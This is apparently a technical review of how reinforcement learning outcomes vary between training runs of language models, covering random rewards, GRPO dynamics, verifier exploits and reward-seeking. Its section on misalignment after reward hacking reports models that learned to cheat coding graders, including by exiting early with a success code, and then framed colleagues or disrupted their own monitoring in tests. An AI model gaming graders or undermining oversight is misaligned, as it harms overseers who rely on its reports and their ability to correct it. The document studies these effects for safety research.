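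When a model generates its own rewards for reasoning, it may reward a confident mistake too highly and so reinforce it, according to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) argues that the reward signal also gets worse during training, because the model earns reward for conforming to what it already believes. In its example, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on mathematics problems without known answers and earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The model's reasoning became shorter and its answers less varied. This loss of variety occurs within a run, but runs could still differ greatly from one another, since each can narrow to different answers.

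GRPO also magnifies small differences in the ratings. If fifteen of sixteen rollouts get a 9 and one gets an 8, the 8 has an advantage of −3.87 and each 9 has +0.26. The advantages would be the same if the 8 were a 0. Before training, the model answered the plain rating question with a single number in only 71 of 248 cases, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. So the rating differences that drove the early updates may often have been small, or due to chance in sampling the number.

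Finally, many different policies can earn this reward equally well. Once the model gives a 9 to all sixteen answers to a prompt, every advantage is zero and the prompt no longer changes the policy, whatever persona it has by then. Updates from a mathematics problem also stop when all sixteen answers are correct, but by then the runs at least agree on the answer.

### Random rewards

Mao and colleagues rewarded each response by the equivalent of a coin toss, regardless of its content. They prove that this reward carries no information about which responses are correct, so the probability of any particular course of training would be the same if correct answers were defined differently.

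The advantages are then independent of the responses and average zero, so for responses sampled from the current policy the expected update is zero as well:

E[ A · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = E[A] · E[ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = 0

Each update still moves the weights in a random direction, and these moves accumulate as in a random walk. If the moves were independent and equal in size, 500 of them would typically carry the model about as far as 22 moves in one consistent direction (√500 ≈ 22).

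Average accuracy can change even though the average update is zero, because opposite changes in the weights don't have equal effects on accuracy. Suppose a change in one direction raises a model's accuracy from 13% to 70% by getting it to apply arithmetic it already knows, while the opposite change lowers it to 10%. If coin tosses send half the runs each way, average accuracy rises to 40%. For a model that already uses what it knows, most random changes would reduce accuracy, so the average would fall.

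Mao and colleagues observed something close to the first case. They started eight random-reward runs from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B's mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses more selected, task-focused data. Average accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose by 26.8 points, from 13.5% to 40.3%. Practically all of the gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The reported figures imply that the average change in the other four was between −6 and +4 points, so the overall mean is not typical of either group.

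The experiment with pre-generated responses mentioned earlier used two neighbouring checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and the other from the start of mid-training. Each checkpoint trained on responses that either it or the other had produced. In each of the 16 paired replicates, both checkpoints received the same responses, random rewards and initial adapter weights, so only the model being trained differed.

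| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 | +11.7 |

The last column, derived from the other figures, shows how misleading the best run can be. The mid-training model got its highest score with the pretraining model's responses, but its average gain was three times as large with its own responses. A researcher who reported only the best of 16 runs would rank the two sources of responses in the wrong order.

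The pairing also offers evidence about why random rewards help at all. The two models received the same wrong answers with the same rewards, but the mid-training model still gained more, so something about the model itself must matter. The difference doesn't fit an explanation that Mao and colleagues attribute to earlier work, that more accurate models lose less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that the mid-training model has abilities it does not yet use reliably, though they say the change may be superficial, such as a better way of choosing the next token.

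Random rewards do not help in general. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Some of this variation could be chance, since results in the eight runs above had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, which gives their mean a standard error of about 10. The 32 earlier runs with the mathematics instruction are a larger sample, but the reported 68.5% is again the best result and does not show how a typical run did.

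Rewards for correct answers gave much more consistent results. Starting from the last pretraining checkpoint, four runs with correct rewards went from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%. They gained 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 points for random rewards from the same checkpoint. Given that average, three of the four runs must have ended above 85%. The other run was more than 20 points behind them after 500 steps, and only longer training would show whether it was learning slowly or had stopped improving.

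### Misalignment after reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. This spread from narrow to general misbehavior is called *emergent misalignment*. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. Its setup allowed three ways of cheating on programming problems, including making the program exit early with a code that signals success.

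In one version of the experiment, the Institute fine-tuned two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats. It then gave each model ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning with prompts that didn't mention the cheats, with two reinforcement learning runs per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

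Agreement between two runs is weak evidence. Under the bound from the section on numbers of runs, the true share of successful runs could be as low as 22% after two successes in two runs, and as high as 78% after two failures. The GPT-OSS models were at least able to learn the cheats, since all four models learned to cheat when a configuration error led the Institute to combine the documents with prompts describing the cheats.

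The Institute then ran six misalignment tests on the models that cheated. One test gives the model a chance to frame a colleague, and another gives it a chance to disrupt monitoring of its own behaviour. The average covers all six tests.

| Model and version | Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents | 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
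| Olmo 7B, documents and prompts | 1 | 44% | 2% | 10.1% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompts | 2 | 71% | 3% | 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The two 7B runs of the document version differ by 26 points on the colleague test. With 100 responses per model, sampling would give that difference a standard error of about 7 points, so noise is unlikely to explain it. The 10-point difference between the 32B runs could be noise at the same sample size. In the combined version, the 7B runs differ by 27 points, but the run labelled 2 now has the higher rate. A seed number has no consistent effect across setups.

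Averaging hides most of this variation. The first two rows differ by only 2.8 points on average, because a 26-point difference on one test adds only 4.3 points to an average of six tests, and the second run was slightly worse on three other tests.

The two pairs of 7B runs suggest that the standard deviation between runs on the colleague test is very roughly 18 points, after subtracting evaluation noise and assuming 100 responses. If that estimate is right, an experiment with one run per condition could reliably detect a change to the setup only if the change shifted the rate by about 50 points or more, assuming it left the spread between runs the same.

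Anthropic had found that inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable, reduces misalignment elsewhere. The Institute tried six prompts with one run each, and prompts of this kind produced the highest rates on the colleague and monitoring tests. The Institute did not treat this as contradicting Anthropic's finding, since the rates were low on most tests and the error bars were fairly wide. Having only one run per prompt weakens the comparison further, because results can differ between runs of the same setup.

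The replication has other limits. The pairs share their earlier training on documents and instructions, so they show only the variance from reinforcement learning. The Institute also picked the checkpoint for most tests by hand, just after cheating had peaked. This puts the runs at a similar stage, but the choice depends on judgement. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero before the model learned to cheat a second time, so two such runs can look quite different at the same step just because the reward is low in one of them.

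Factors other than cheating also contributed to the rise in misalignment. Fine-tuning on the documents alone raised average misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own model. The 7B model drifted slightly towards misalignment even in a control version with the loopholes closed. The Institute concluded that cheating was consistent across its runs, but emergent misalignment was not. Since the two studies used different models, environments and training software, chance can't be assumed to explain the gap between their results.

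### An effect that changed sign

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied whether a model's written reasoning influences its decision. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to read part of a group conversation, reason about it, and then choose to speak or stay silent. They did three runs with each of two rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness reward added 0.3 for a correct decision that would have changed if the reasoning had been cut short.

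To measure the influence of the reasoning, Mendi and Bent cut it off halfway and checked whether the model still made the same decision. In the starting model, 27.7% of decisions changed. Because the interruption alone might change a decision, whatever the missing text said, they also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed 40.3% of decisions. The difference, 0.126, is the *dependence gap*. A positive gap means that half of the model's own reasoning preserves the original decision more often than filler does, so the content has some influence. The gap is negative when the half-finished reasoning changes more decisions than filler.

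| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

All six gaps are statistically significant when tested on the individual decisions. The gap is negative in the second accuracy run (p = 0.0015) and positive in the third (p = 0.00000025). Both results can be right because each test concerns one finished model. Neither test measures the accuracy reward's typical effect, for which the sample size is three runs.

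The difference between the two means is 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054, so there is no good evidence that the faithfulness reward helped. With only one run of each reward, the result would have depended on which runs were compared. Of the nine possible pairs, the faithfulness run has the larger gap in six, the accuracy run has the larger gap in two, and one pair is tied. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the run, not the test question, as the unit of comparison between rewards.

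One likely reason for the wide spread is that very little of the training data had any effect, so chance mattered more. In the original configuration, all eight rollouts received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, and such groups produce no update. A run of 150 steps with 16 prompts each therefore learned from only about 150 groups, or 1,200 of its 19,200 rollouts.

The faithfulness bonus can give different scores to correct decisions, so it may have reduced the spread by giving more groups a usable signal. Three runs on each side are too few to tell, since a ratio of variances this large in either direction would come up by chance about 13% of the time.

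The experiment used one model, one task and synthetic conversations. Mendi and Bent also think the faithfulness bonus targeted the wrong thing, since a model can become sensitive to any interruption of its reasoning without relying more on the content of that reasoning. So even this bonus did not directly reward a larger dependence gap.

A single run can still show that an outcome is possible. Mendi and Bent did one run with a penalty for staying silent when the model should have spoken, and the share of missed opportunities fell from 57.9% in the starting model to 15.8%. The model kept reasoning in every case, but it also interrupted far too often. They claim only that this outcome can occur.

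### How the spread relates to the reward

The size of the spread means little without the size of the change that training produced. A standard deviation of 14 points is small next to a gain of 80 and large next to a gain of 5. Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison, with the standard deviations for arithmetic worked out from the reported means and ranges:

| Trait | Did the reward pay for it? | Runs | Mean change (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
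|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, correct rewards (Mao and colleagues) | Yes | 4 | +79.5 | About 14 |
| Arithmetic, random rewards (Mao and colleagues) | No | 8 | +26.8 | About 30 |
| Dependence gap, accuracy reward (Mendi and Bent) | No | 3 | −9.7 | 9.1 |

When the trait was rewarded, all runs moved a long way in the same direction, and chance affected how far each had moved. In the other two rows, the differences between runs are about as large as the average change, so one run is a poor guide to the next. The two arithmetic rows start from different checkpoints, which may explain part of the contrast.

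Cheating earned reward in the Institute's Olmo runs and appeared in every one of them. In the *QLPO* runs, response length, which the reward ignored, varied far more than accuracy. The personas can't be classed as either rewarded or ignored traits, because the reward changed along with them.

The willingness to frame a colleague is a different case because the test situation was far from anything in training. The two 7B models had both learned to cheat at programming, but no episode rewarded or penalized how they treated a colleague, so whatever they did on that test was a side effect of updates made for other reasons. McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models likewise differed mainly on sentences unlike those in their training data.

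Traits distant from the training task do not always vary widely between runs. On the Institute's general alignment questions, the two 32B models both gave misaligned answers 1.5% of the time. A trait can vary between runs only if training changes it, and a strong tendency in the starting model may prevent that change. Reported results are also biased toward unusual findings, because a research team that repeats a run and finds nothing unusual has less reason to write about it. A fairer comparison would measure rewarded, ignored and distant traits in the same set of runs, ideally ten or more.

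## What the starting model and the reward settle in advance

In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, if one of two runs from the same model learned to cheat, the other always did too, but the outcome differed between models. Other repeated experiments show a similar pattern. Even where the reward allows several behaviors, runs from one starting model often learn the same one, because the model already tended toward it before reinforcement learning began. Chance matters most when this tendency is weak compared with the noise of training.

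### Choices the reward leaves open

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested this in an artificial world small enough to calculate the correct probabilities exactly. Two independent hidden processes generate a stream of tokens from a set of six, divided into three classes of two. The first process mostly determines the class, and the second influences which of the two tokens appears.

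The team trained small four-layer transformers to predict this stream until their predictions were almost as good as possible. During reinforcement learning, the model had to name a token at certain points in the stream. It earned a reward of 1 if the token's class matched the current state of the first process. Both tokens in a class earned the same reward.

Each pretrained model already favored one of the two tokens or the other, depending on the recent stream. Li and colleagues used a slope to measure how reinforcement learning changed these preferences. A slope of 1 means that training left them unchanged, and a higher slope means that it exaggerated them. A slope near 0 means that the model outputs the same token whatever the stream contains.

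The 48 repetitions without a KL penalty used three pretrained models, eight new seeds for each model, and two versions of the update. One version was GRPO, and the other used the exact gradient, which removes sampling randomness by averaging over every token the model might name. All 48 runs ended in the same kind of collapse, with each class reduced largely to one token. The slope fell to between 0.39 and 0.51 under GRPO and to between 0.11 and 0.16 under the exact gradient. In twelve control runs with a KL penalty of strength 0.04, the slope ended between 0.96 and 1.00.

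Across three models, three classes and two versions of the update, all eight seeds also settled on the same token in 17 of the 18 combinations. If each run had picked by coin toss, all eight would have matched only once in 128 times. The winning token was the one the pretrained model had preferred on average in only five of the nine combinations of model and class, so the average starting probabilities would not have reliably predicted it.

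Li and colleagues had expected training to strengthen whichever token was already more likely after each stream, as happens in the softmax model from earlier sections, where each stream has its own scores. But a network uses the same weights for every stream, so an update that makes a token more likely after one stream also makes it slightly more likely after others. This shared shift grows exponentially from any small asymmetry in the pretrained network for as long as the model is still learning the rewarded task. In these models, it overtook the differences between streams before the reward levelled off.

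In the one exceptional combination, the shift was slow under GRPO, and two of the eight seeds settled on the other token. With the exact gradient, all eight runs settled on the same token. Chance in sampling evidently determined the outcome under GRPO because the built-in asymmetry was too weak to do so.

The 48 matching runs are limited evidence because each combination of starting model and update had only eight. By the bound from the section on numbers of runs, up to 31% of runs in any one combination could end differently. The narrow range of slopes makes a minority that large less likely, but it can't rule out a rare second outcome.

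Results varied more in two other artificial worlds, where the team trained three pretrained models with six seeds each. In one, the final slopes were 0.66 to 0.82 for the first model, 1.13 to 1.28 for the second and 1.17 to 1.38 for the third. In the other, one model's slope ended near 2 in every run, and the other two models' slopes ended much lower. Within each world, final slopes from the same pretrained model differed by at most 0.26.

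The three pretrained models in each world had learned the same task almost perfectly and differed only by chance in pretraining. So the result depended on the pretraining seed rather than the reinforcement learning seed. Someone who repeated only the reinforcement learning stage would see a reproducible result and might wrongly attribute it to the reward.

The direction of the change doesn't carry over to language models. When Li and colleagues gave a similar task to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, training without a KL penalty made existing preferences ten to twenty times stronger, and no run collapsed. The experiments also involve only single decisions that never become part of the model's later input. In a long chain of reasoning, one different token can change everything after it, so chance has more ways to affect a run.

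### Starting models that look alike

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the alignment-relevant properties a model has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. If these properties largely determine the outcome, a developer would want to measure them before that training starts, though ordinary behavioural tests may not be enough.

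Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of them. All six then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

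At this stage the web and safety models were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained all six models on the same 60,000 pairs of answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The pairs were not specifically about refusal, and training on them made the models refuse less.

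| Test of harmful requests | Refusal lost, web model (points) | Refusal lost, safety model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 0.2 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 ± 1.5 | 27.8 ± 0.6 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 ± 1.2 | 35.7 ± 0.6 |
| Average | 32.2 ± 0.8 | 24.0 ± 0.1 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across three seeds. On average, the safety model lost 8.2 points less, about nine times the standard deviation of that difference. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. Safety text didn't protect refusal if ordinary web text came after it, so the order of the data mattered as well as the content.

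DPO uses a fixed set of answers, so it lacks the feedback loop of reinforcement learning. But Lu and colleagues found the same divergence when they used GRPO to teach the web and safety models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models learned the task equally well, and the safety model again lost far less of its tendency to refuse. The direction of this difference depended on the starting model, even though refusal had no effect on the reward and so could have drifted at random.

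The three seeded runs repeated the instruction training and everything after it, but not the earlier training on the extra 500 million tokens, so some of the difference between the two models could come from chance in that earlier stage. A replication on a second model family, Pythia-1B, makes chance less likely to be the main explanation. The effect shrank to almost nothing when the extra text made up only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training, so it may matter little for models trained on trillions of tokens unless the final stage is correspondingly large.

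### When correct answers and exploits earn the same reward

A reward can produce a consistent outcome without favouring it over every alternative. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Qwen2-0.5B had to convert six digits into twelve using a table of replacements, but the grader checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the same reward as solving the task.

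Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning had taught the model both to solve problems and to exploit the grader. It solved 30.5% of the test problems and exploited the grader on 39.1%. After 20 rounds of GRPO, it solved 2.2% and exploited the grader on 97.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across five seeds for each figure. Correctness fell in all five runs. The runs agreed even though each round used only 16 responses, which leaves plenty of sampling noise.

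The softmax model correctly predicts the direction of this change but greatly underestimates its size. In the model, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours becomes even more common relative to the other. Starting from these percentages, with a separate score for each behaviour, exploits would make up about 72% of accepted answers by the time the grader accepted 99.4% of all answers. In the experiment, they made up 97.8%.

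Shared weights probably explain much of the gap. The paper proves that, under the exact gradient, the exploits' share of accepted answers grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Here q is that share, and the vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions of weight change that make exploits, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if changing the weights to favour correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the vectors stay the same.

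With a separate score for each of the three behaviours, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The exploits' share then grows if it starts above one half and shrinks if it starts below. When behaviours share weights, the tipping point can be lower. In one of the paper's simulations, exploits grew from a starting share of 30%. Correctness rose for a while, because the model was producing fewer rejected answers, and then fell as exploits replaced correct answers too. With a starting share of 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. At 10%, it was still rising when the simulation ended.

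The language model runs started with exploit shares of 56% and, in a second version, 61%, so exploits were the expected outcome even under the simple majority rule. Five seeds with matching results from such a start don't show what would happen closer to the tipping point. According to the paper, the two starting models also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the exploit share.

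Changing the training signal reversed the outcome, so the original starting point evidently favoured exploits only under the original reward. In further runs from the same starting models, the training program checked which accepted answers were really correct and corrected each update accordingly. Correctness rose and exploits fell in all ten runs, five from each starting model. By the end of training, the model solved an average of 97.2% of problems when the program checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it checked only a random quarter of them.

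### Selection and drift

The *behavioral selection model* describes this interaction between starting point and reward in general terms. In this model, a cognitive pattern, such as a habit of reasoning about how to get a high score, becomes common if it was reasonably likely to begin with and leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce the pattern. This resembles Bayesian updating, which multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence. The best policy under a KL penalty, given in the section on self-reinforcement, has exactly that form.

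Several research teams are trying to turn such arguments into measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for identifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* takes a related approach using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a single update, the equation can be written as

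change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E′[Δs]

Each response has a trait score s, and w is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term, *selection*, is positive if the responses that became more likely tend to have more of the trait. The second, *transmission*, is the change in each response's trait score, averaged over the updated policy. This term is zero for length, because the same text always has the same length. It can be nonzero for a trait such as how strongly a text activates some feature inside the model, because an update can change that.

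The paper tested the equation on such internal features. It identified them with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activity into many components. It then trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO for 20 steps and kept the relevant internal representation fixed, so that only selection could change the average. The equation accurately accounted for the changes. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but features differed in how far they moved and by what path.

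The Price equation holds for any update, including one caused by a lucky sample, because w is calculated from the actual change in the probabilities. In a single run, the equation's selection term therefore includes the effects of both reward and chance. To forecast a change, a researcher has to replace w with the change expected from the reward, and the result describes the average run. The spread of runs around that average is called *drift*.

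The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes forecasts of this kind. Its equation for the average reward R is

dR/dt = κη σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts and κη is a constant for the training recipe. Reward rises quickly while a group contains both good and bad answers and stops rising when all answers score the same. After fitting the constant to one run, the Beam team predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions account for about 62% of the variance. Chance may explain part of the rest, but so may anything the equation leaves out.

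A second equation applies to particular behaviours and uses each behaviour's *selective advantage*, which is how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives within the group. Using measurements taken before training began, the equation predicted whether different reward functions would strengthen or suppress a misbehaviour. The team used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced habits such as unnecessary Markdown formatting.

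The longer the runs, the smaller the advantage needed for them to agree. Suppose chance moves the log-odds of a trait by about 0.05 per step. If the steps are independent, the spread between runs after 400 steps is 0.05 × √400 = 1. A reward that adds 0.01 per step moves the average by 4 in that time, and practically every run moves in the same direction. If the reward adds only 0.001 per step, the average moves by 0.4, and about a third of runs move the wrong way. After 1,600 steps, the average has moved by 1.6 and the spread has grown to 2, so about a fifth of runs have still moved the wrong way.

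This calculation leaves out the feedback loop and the slowdown as rewards become equal, but it explains why a weak correlation with reward can look like randomness in short runs and like a consistent effect in long ones. A trait can therefore be under selection even if it shifts in different directions across three runs.

*Physics of RL* applies selection to *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons explicitly about what will earn reward. It hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more diverse. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if the training is more diverse. When initial frequency and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. Apollo Research's framework also predicts that more varied training, with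 the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments.

The softmax model gives a simple version of this boundary. Suppose there are K environments, each with its own trick. In each environment, the model starts by using the trick in a fraction q of its responses and reward-seeking in a fraction p, and both earn the same reward. An update in one environment strengthens reward-seeking in all of them, but strengthens only that environment's trick. While all these behaviours are rare, the reciprocal of reward-seeking's current share falls K times as fast as the reciprocal of a trick's, so reward-seeking becomes common first if Kp > q. If each trick starts at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.01%, this requires more than 100 environments.

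This assumes that what the model learns in one environment transfers completely to the others. With partial transfer, the number would be higher. *Physics of RL* also introduces the idea that patterns can differ in *learnability*, which measuring only their starting frequency and reward would miss. For example, reasoning about reward may earn little reward at first but improve faster than a fixed trick, because it leads the model to try more effective strategies.

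### Thresholds between predictable and random outcomes

Far from such a boundary, repeated runs should agree. Close to it, a little luck can put them on different sides. Suppose a model has a built-in lean towards one of two outcomes, and that chance adds a normally distributed push before the feedback loop takes over. The ratio of the lean to the standard deviation of that push determines how random the setup looks:

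| Lean divided by spread from chance | Runs that follow the lean | Chance that eight runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 25% |
| 2 | 98% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

A modest change to the setup can therefore make runs much less likely to agree. Quadrupling the learning rate, for example, roughly doubles the random push. This would lower a lean-to-push ratio of 2 to about 1, and the chance that eight runs agree would fall from 83% to about 25%. Switching to a starting model with half the lean would have the same effect. Mistral's recurring persona and Llama's many different ones, described in the previous section, could reflect a strong lean in Mistral and a weak one in Llama.

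*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates the thresholds for models that learn without an answer key and earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Without a countermeasure, such a model ends up always giving the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. Trainers therefore add exploration, which keeps the probability spread over several answers.

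In the simplest version of the model, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often. The strength c has two thresholds, 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, these are 0.10 and about 0.28.

- With c below 0.10, the policy almost always commits to whichever answer started with the highest probability.
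- With c above 0.28, it always returns to an even spread.
- In between, both results are stable, and the starting probabilities decide which one occurs.

For a policy with one leading answer and nine equally likely others, the dividing line in the middle range is the smaller solution M of c = (n/(n − 1)) M(1 − M), with n = 10. At c = 0.2, it is about 23.5%. A model that starts with its leading answer at 23% ends up giving each answer 10% of the time, while one that starts at 24% ends up giving its leading answer 76% of the time.

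These calculations follow the average update and leave out chance. In a real run with sampled answers, under every seed, a problem whose leader starts at 40% would probably end in commitment, and one whose leader starts at 12% would probably end in an even spread. If the leader starts near 23.5%, either outcome is possible. One training run on many problems can therefore include some whose outcome is practically fixed and others whose outcome depends on the seed.

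The learning rate can also move a setup across a threshold, depending on how the trainer implements exploration. If exploration goes through the same calculations as the reward, Hwang and Hwang prove that under exact gradients the learning rate doesn't move the thresholds. But if the trainer mixes a fixed amount ε of exploration into the policy after every step, the outcome depends on ε/η, where η is the learning rate. In the version of their model that uses the natural gradient, a setup with ε/η = 0.3 always keeps its answers spread out. Raising the learning rate by half lowers the ratio to 0.2, where the outcome depends on the starting policy. Quadrupling the original rate lowers the ratio to 0.075, where the policy converges to one answer.

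A common way to encourage exploration is to add a bonus for rare answers, but whether the bonus prevents collapse can depend on when the program adds it. For policies with one leading answer, Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation prevents collapse if its coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of samples per group. For groups of 16, that is about 0.37. If the program adds the bonus after the division, the coefficient has to be two to three times as large, so 0.5 would no longer be enough. In tests on competition mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the measured thresholds were close to the predicted ones.

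In Li and colleagues' artificial world, the KL penalty under GRPO also has a threshold, somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. The model's original preferences between equally rewarded tokens collapse below it and survive above it. Two well-known earlier recipes for language models used strengths of 0.04 and 0.001, and most recent ones use no penalty. The exact threshold may be different in language models, but the choice of penalty strength could still determine whether a model keeps its original preferences.

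The outcome of RL can also go from random to predictable as a model's pretraining continues. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved only about 2% of school mathematics problems, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. GRPO from this checkpoint raised accuracy to about 18% with one seed but hardly improved it with another. By 10 billion tokens, this dependence on the seed had disappeared.

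The split occurred even though these runs used large batches of 16,384 rollouts per step (512 prompts with 32 rollouts each). The cause is unclear, but Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes falls into a distinct failure mode, in which it earns reward on held-out problems only for using the right format. The training reward curves for the two seeds were nearly identical, so someone watching only those curves would have had no warning.

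Across checkpoints, the base model's success rate predicted its success rate after reinforcement learning reasonably well. But for the early checkpoints, the main results include only the seeds that improved. Those results show what reinforcement learning can achieve from a weak starting model, but a single run could do much worse.

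## What it means to say that an episode caused a trait

Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks at the end of a run, and the log shows that the grader first rewarded it for cheating at step 10. It is tempting to say that the model cheats because of that episode. The claim has at least three readings:

- *Deletion with fixed data.* If the trainer removed the episode and trained on all the later episodes exactly as they stand in the log, the final model would not cheat.
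- *Deletion with a rerun.* If the trainer removed the episode and let the model generate new rollouts from that point, the final model would not cheat.
- *Change in probability.* Over many continuations of the run, cheating is more common with the episode than without it.

### One episode, three answers

Assume that a model ends up cheating if the grader rewards an exploit at least three times within 300 steps. In run A, rewarded exploits occur at random at a rate of 0.01 per step, regardless of earlier rewards. In run B, the rate is 0.003 per step until the first reward and 0.03 afterwards, because the first reward makes the exploit more common.

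| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded exploits in the log | 3, the first at step 10 | 9, the first at step 50 |
| Does the model cheat after deletion of the first, with fixed data? | No | Yes |
| Does it cheat in one rerun without the first? | Yes | No |
| Continuations that cheat, with the first | 79% | Over 99% |
| Continuations that cheat, without the first | 55% | 42% |

The rerun row gives the likelier result in each case, but a rerun could go either way.

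Deleting the first reward from run A's log leaves two, so a model trained on that fixed data doesn't cheat. In a live run, however, the model would keep producing rollouts and would earn 2.9 more rewards on average over the remaining 290 steps. It needs two more to start cheating if the first reward counts and three if it doesn't, so the probability that it cheats is 79% with the first reward and 55% without it.

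In run B, eight rewards remain after the deletion, so with fixed data the episode seems to make no difference, but most of those eight probably exist only because the first reward made the exploit ten times as common. Deletion with fixed data can therefore overstate an episode's effect, because it ignores replacements that would have arrived, or understate it, because it keeps later episodes that the deleted one caused. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples has neither problem, since the model doesn't generate its own training data.

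A single training rerun with an episode deleted would differ from the original run even if the deletion had no effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares post-training runs that share a base model, a seed and a way of splitting the work across machines. In short tests, the losses of two such runs agreed for two steps and diverged at step 3. Testing whether an episode caused a trait therefore also requires reruns with nothing deleted, for comparison.

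In GRPO, an episode also affects the advantages of the others in its group. If only one of eight rollouts earned a reward, deleting it leaves seven equal rewards, so none of the eight contributes to the update. A researcher could instead replace the rollout with a fresh sample, but that sample might contain the exploit again.

### How easily another episode could take its place

If rewarded exploits arrive at two per step, deleting the first delays the next by about half a step on average, and the trait appears anyway. At 0.003 per step, the average wait for a replacement is 333 steps, longer than the whole run. Suppose for the moment that a single reward is enough to establish the trait. If λ is the rate per step and n the number of steps left, the chance that no replacement arrives is e^(−λn). For an episode near the start of a 300-step run, this gives:

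| Rewarded exploits per step | Average wait for a replacement | Chance that deletion prevents the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 steps | Practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 5% |
| 0.003 | 333 steps | 41% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 74% |

Two episodes could have the same text, reward and effect on the weights, yet one could matter far more because episodes that could have taken its place were rarer. Examining the two episodes alone would not reveal this difference.

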